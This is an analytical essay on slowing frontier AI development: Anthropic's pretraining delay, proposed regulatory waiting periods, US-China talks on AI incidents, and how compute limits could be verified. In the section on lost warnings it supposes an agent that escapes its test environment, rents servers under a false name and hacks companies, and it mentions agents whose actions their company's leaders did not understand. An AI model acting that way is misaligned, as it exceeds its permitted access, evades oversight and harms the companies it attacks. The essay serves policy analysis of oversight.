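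Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Smaller research projects are continuing. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

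WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 60-day wait would set a developer back that long only if each new model made research more than three times as fast. Google showed no sign of following Anthropic's example. It had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

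Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is finished. But on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something.

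Public reaction to METR's assessment can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already decided on it before the assessment was published on 5 November. The company's leaders had seen the internal figures long before anyone else, and METR had been working in its offices since August, so private information about the pace of research may well have led to some restraint. But according to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft.

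The 14-day wait is even harder to verify from outside. Someone would have to examine which projects used the new model and judge whether each was safety work. Embedded evaluators could do this if they could read the usage logs. According to Diario TI, Anthropic is working with METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American government's AI testing centre. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say that anyone checks the wait. Publishing an evaluator's confirmation after each wait would be an easy way to answer this objection, and it could reassure rivals about Anthropic's conduct, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

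Restraint doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day because a major index was adding the company.

### A ban, a weak law or a powerful regulator

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered Amodei's essay the same evening, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

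Amodei's plan depends on regulators judging correctly whether each new model is safe enough. The bill avoids this weakness because its general pause would apply even if they couldn't tell. But its permanent ban would still need a test for when a system surpasses people, and AI already surpasses them at some tasks while failing at others they find easy. Amodei objects to any pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection is weaker if other countries also accept the pause, and Zvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support one on those terms.

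Some critics who don't necessarily want a ban also find Amodei's plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating" from its current pace. The timeline above partly supports him, since a 60-day wait adds only 12 days when each model speeds up research by a quarter. But his claim is too strong, because under the plan an agency could also stop the acceleration by setting low capability thresholds. Amodei hasn't said where the thresholds should be, so it's unknown whether an agency would set them that low.

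Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models case by case can't work, because scientists can't reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would continue to build dangerous systems "with a stamp of approval". A regulator could refuse permission when tests are inconclusive, but that would be close to a pause, and companies would press it to approve their models anyway.

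Other critics worry about giving a regulator that much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Independent testing, published reasons for each decision and a right to appeal to a court would reduce the danger of abuse. But a company that could keep a model running during a long appeal might avoid the limit in practice.

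Le Pogam also thinks the rules would favour established companies that can afford many lawyers. The plan exempts smaller developers, but they would have to comply as they approached the frontier. The effect on them depends on what Amodei means by a "much more capable" model. If the wait applies only to models that beat the best in the industry, a company that is catching up could avoid it while the leaders waited. If it applies to any model that beats the same company's previous one, it would hold back challengers too.

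The most damaging criticism concerns what Anthropic asks for in private. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and outside evaluation. An Anthropic policy official then said the company would revise the part on state laws.

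Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. Amodei has since promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested a fair test of that promise, which is to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Nobody had introduced a bill to set the speed limit by the end of November. The proposal had no legislative text or sponsor, and Anthropic's October draft was still a lobbying document. Congress had not passed the Casar and Sanders bill, which will lapse if it doesn't pass before the session ends in early January 2027. Casar and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

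## The United States and China: exchanging information without agreeing to slow down

Any law that slows American developers faces the objection that Chinese developers would carry on. The two governments began to talk about AI in 2026. By November they had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

### The September agreement

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May, their first since 2024, according to the news agency IANS. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*. President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later. By the time he left, the two sides had agreed on a channel for AI incidents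 and a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits.

Each government published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both countries would use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) calls the same talks an "AI dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names hardly matters, but neither account defines "incident", so each government could apply that word differently.

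China's commerce ministry added that the dialogue is part of the existing trade talks, led by He and Bessent, and that they had already held a first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This puts two powerful officials behind the dialogue, but a trade dispute could also interrupt it, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has let another dispute stop a safety dialogue before, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

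### What November added

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the next meetings to lead the countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people's judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. He also expected a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Shared testing methods could one day help to define a limit, because any limit would require both countries to measure models in the same way. But Bessent made no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

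Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Xi called on the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules, since he had just rejected global ones.

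The most specific result came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, so the evidence for this agreement is mainly Bessent's word. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments concern how armed forces use AI and don't limit how fast developers can improve their models.

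The two sides scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what it produced.

### Whether disclosure helped

The best evidence that published incidents influenced the agreement is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the day after he proposed the channel. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he wanted both sides to agree on "the leading AI dangers" and named "uncontrollable agents" first. He also discussed the hack of Hugging Face, the summer's most famous incident, and blamed OpenAI's management for it. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, therefore knew about the incident and was worried about that kind of failure.

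But he mentioned the hack while arguing that developers should be liable for what their systems do, and he didn't give it as the reason for the channel. The AI talks had resumed two months before the hack. Bessent had been alarmed since April, when he learned about Mythos Preview, probably from private briefings. The visit also gave both governments a reason to announce something.

Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Public warnings were a large part of that concern, so they probably helped put AI incidents on the summit's agenda. They didn't bring either government closer to limiting AI development. Shortly before the meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and "That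 is China's position also" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

It is harder to tell what influenced the Chinese side. Xi's published remarks are about AI risks in general, and almost any of the year's news could have prompted them.

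### Why neither government wants to slow down

China's foreign ministry dismissed the American executives' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

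The Chinese government takes some of the risks seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. It may be more willing to restrain its own companies than to accept restraint that American companies propose, since Chinese officials have obvious reasons to be suspicious when the companies in the lead suggest that everyone slow down.

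China has more reason to accept a ceiling on capabilities than a limit on the speed of development, while an American government that wants to keep its lead has the opposite preference. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones. If both countries halve their speed, the gap becomes a year, and China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree on a ceiling instead, Chinese developers can catch up before they have to stop.

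Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. After Shenzhen he described American laboratories as "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He reasoned that foreigners will use AI to attack American networks and that the best American models offer the best defence. In April he had warned the heads of major banks because such a model could break into computer systems. On this view, evidence that a model is dangerous in an enemy's hands is also a reason to want a better one.

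The American lead can also be a reason for or against slowing down. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the United States could slow down for a few months and still be ahead, which is close to what Amodei argues. But Chinese models are catching up quickly. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. China calls the accusations groundless. If they are true, slower American development would give Chinese developers less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too.

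In September Bessent said of the American laboratories, "They can slow down anytime they want to." Two months later he said there was "no turning back" and that the government had to make sure the laboratories kept their lead. A company that slowed down on its own would be working against his policy, although the two statements don't strictly conflict, because he never ordered anyone to speed up.

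The United States also hasn't offered China anything in return for restraint. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said in September that export controls weren't on the agenda for the AI talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the leader rewards a laggard for holding back. A bargain like that would require a very different American policy.

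### How a warning could get lost

Governments can share only what they know, and Lee and Hedlin think the most urgent problem with the new channel is that neither country has a reliable way to get the information from its own developers. Neither American federal law nor the White House accord requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

Suppose an agent that a Californian company is testing escapes its test environment, rents servers under a false name and starts breaking into companies in several countries, including China. Someone at the company first has to notice and understand what is happening. Weeks after one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the first signs, the company's leaders still didn't understand what its agents were doing.

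The company's lawyers then have to decide whether California's law requires a report. If nobody is hurt, they could reasonably conclude that it doesn't, because the attack may fall outside the law's narrow definition of an incident. If they decide it does, the company has 15 days to report the attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, so a company could meet the deadline and still report after the damage was done.

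California's Office of Emergency Services may forward the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. The Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump set up, is developing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could examine the agent, though its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Finally, the report has to reach Bessent's side of the dialogue, and officials have to agree to tell Beijing that an American system is attacking Chinese companies. They may hesitate if the warning would reveal a software flaw that American spies use or could look like an admission of a deliberate attack.

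Now suppose the agent comes from a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Chinese government can demand information from companies more easily than the US government can, and since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But several bodies share authority over AI, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the national planning commission. According to Lee and Hedlin, some agencies lack the technical skills to assess advanced models, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't make a company hand over its internal logs. The internet regulator could therefore hear about a break-in without learning that an AI agent had acted on its own.

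If someone does work that out, a technical agency still has to get the news to He Lifeng, who runs the Chinese side of the dialogue alongside the trade talks. Security officials might object to telling Washington about a dangerous Chinese model while Bessent is using such models to argue for American dominance.

The warning might also never be sent if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. A user in a third country could set an agent loose without the developer knowing. This is a bigger problem for China, whose developers have made rapid progress with open models. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, are working on a scheme that would sort models into three groups: those developers could release fully, those they could release in stages, and those they would hold back until a review was complete.

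Governments have already agreed to share information about nuclear accidents. In April 1986 Sweden detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted there had been an accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident if the radiation could harm them. It lists what the warning must include, such as the time, place and likely cause. The United States and China could adopt a similar list for AI. The convention was probably quick to negotiate because it didn't limit anyone's use of nuclear power. An agreement to share information about AI would have the same advantage, but it wouldn't limit AI development either.

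### A common set of facts

Governments are unlikely to agree on a limit to AI if they disagree about how dangerous it is. The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to settle the facts first. Governments commissioned it at a British summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report reviews evidence about what AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards, but doesn't recommend policies, so rival governments can take part without committing to anything.

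The report relies mostly on published evidence and can't correct for what companies keep secret. Because it is yearly, it also dates quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after the second edition came out. Governments don't have to respond to the findings either, whereas the Montreal Protocol required its members to review their limits regularly in light of new science.

Britain has also proposed a compact on AI for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 normally works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations, so either country could block a compact or ignore it. The next summit is in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump will host it weeks after rejecting global rules in Shenzhen. He has less reason to oppose an agreement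 to share evidence than one that limits development.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which has already tested leading American models, could test models from both countries and tell each government only whether the other's models had passed. This would protect some of the developers' secrets. But China may not trust the institute, because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

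### Checking an agreement on pace

A developer can exceed an agreed limit without causing an incident, so incident reports wouldn't show whether it was complying. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power each country had and what developers were doing with it.

Large data centres are the easiest part to check. Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. In training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the banned training run would need at least

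10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or 29,000 chips for 100 days. With servers and cooling, these would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can see a building that uses so much power, along with its cooling equipment and power lines.

Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are doing. The building would look much the same from above whether a company used all 200,000 of its chips to answer customers' questions or set aside 29,000 for a secret training run. Sales records are also incomplete. China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it is developing its own, and American investigators are looking into possible smuggling. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department will have to find out who is renting them to enforce its November rule. An inspector would need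 the same information, but China would be very unlikely to accept records that the United States had collected in order to hold it back.

To check a training run, inspectors would need the developer's own records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short pieces of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. They wouldn't have to repeat very many. If a developer has falsified 5% of a long log, the chance that inspectors catch it by repeating n pieces at random is

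1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% when n is 60. The method works only on chips that inspectors know about, and no two governments use anything like it. Inspectors would also learn a good deal about how the developer trains its models, which brings back the trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders can check now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
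| Large data centres | Location, size and approximate power use | A way to find small or disguised sites |
| Chips | Sales and export licences | Counts of smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips |
| Size of a training run | Little beyond what the developer reports | Records from the chips, and access to check them |
| Capability of a model | Tests of released models | Access to unreleased ones |
| Use of AI in research | Company figures and some outside assessments | Usage logs and a common measure |

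The limits that would slow AI most directly are the hardest to verify. A cap on computing power is easier to verify than a waiting period, but developers can get around it by using the same chips more efficiently. To verify Amodei's 60-day wait in China, an inspector would have to confirm that engineers in Hangzhou weren't using a finished model to build the next one. Even in San Francisco, METR can investigate this only because Anthropic gives it access.

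The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect from outside the testing country's borders. A first AI agreement might likewise start with information that satellites can confirm. For example, the two governments could exchange lists of their large data centres. This wouldn't slow development, but they would find out whether they could trust each other's figures before they tried to agree on a limit.
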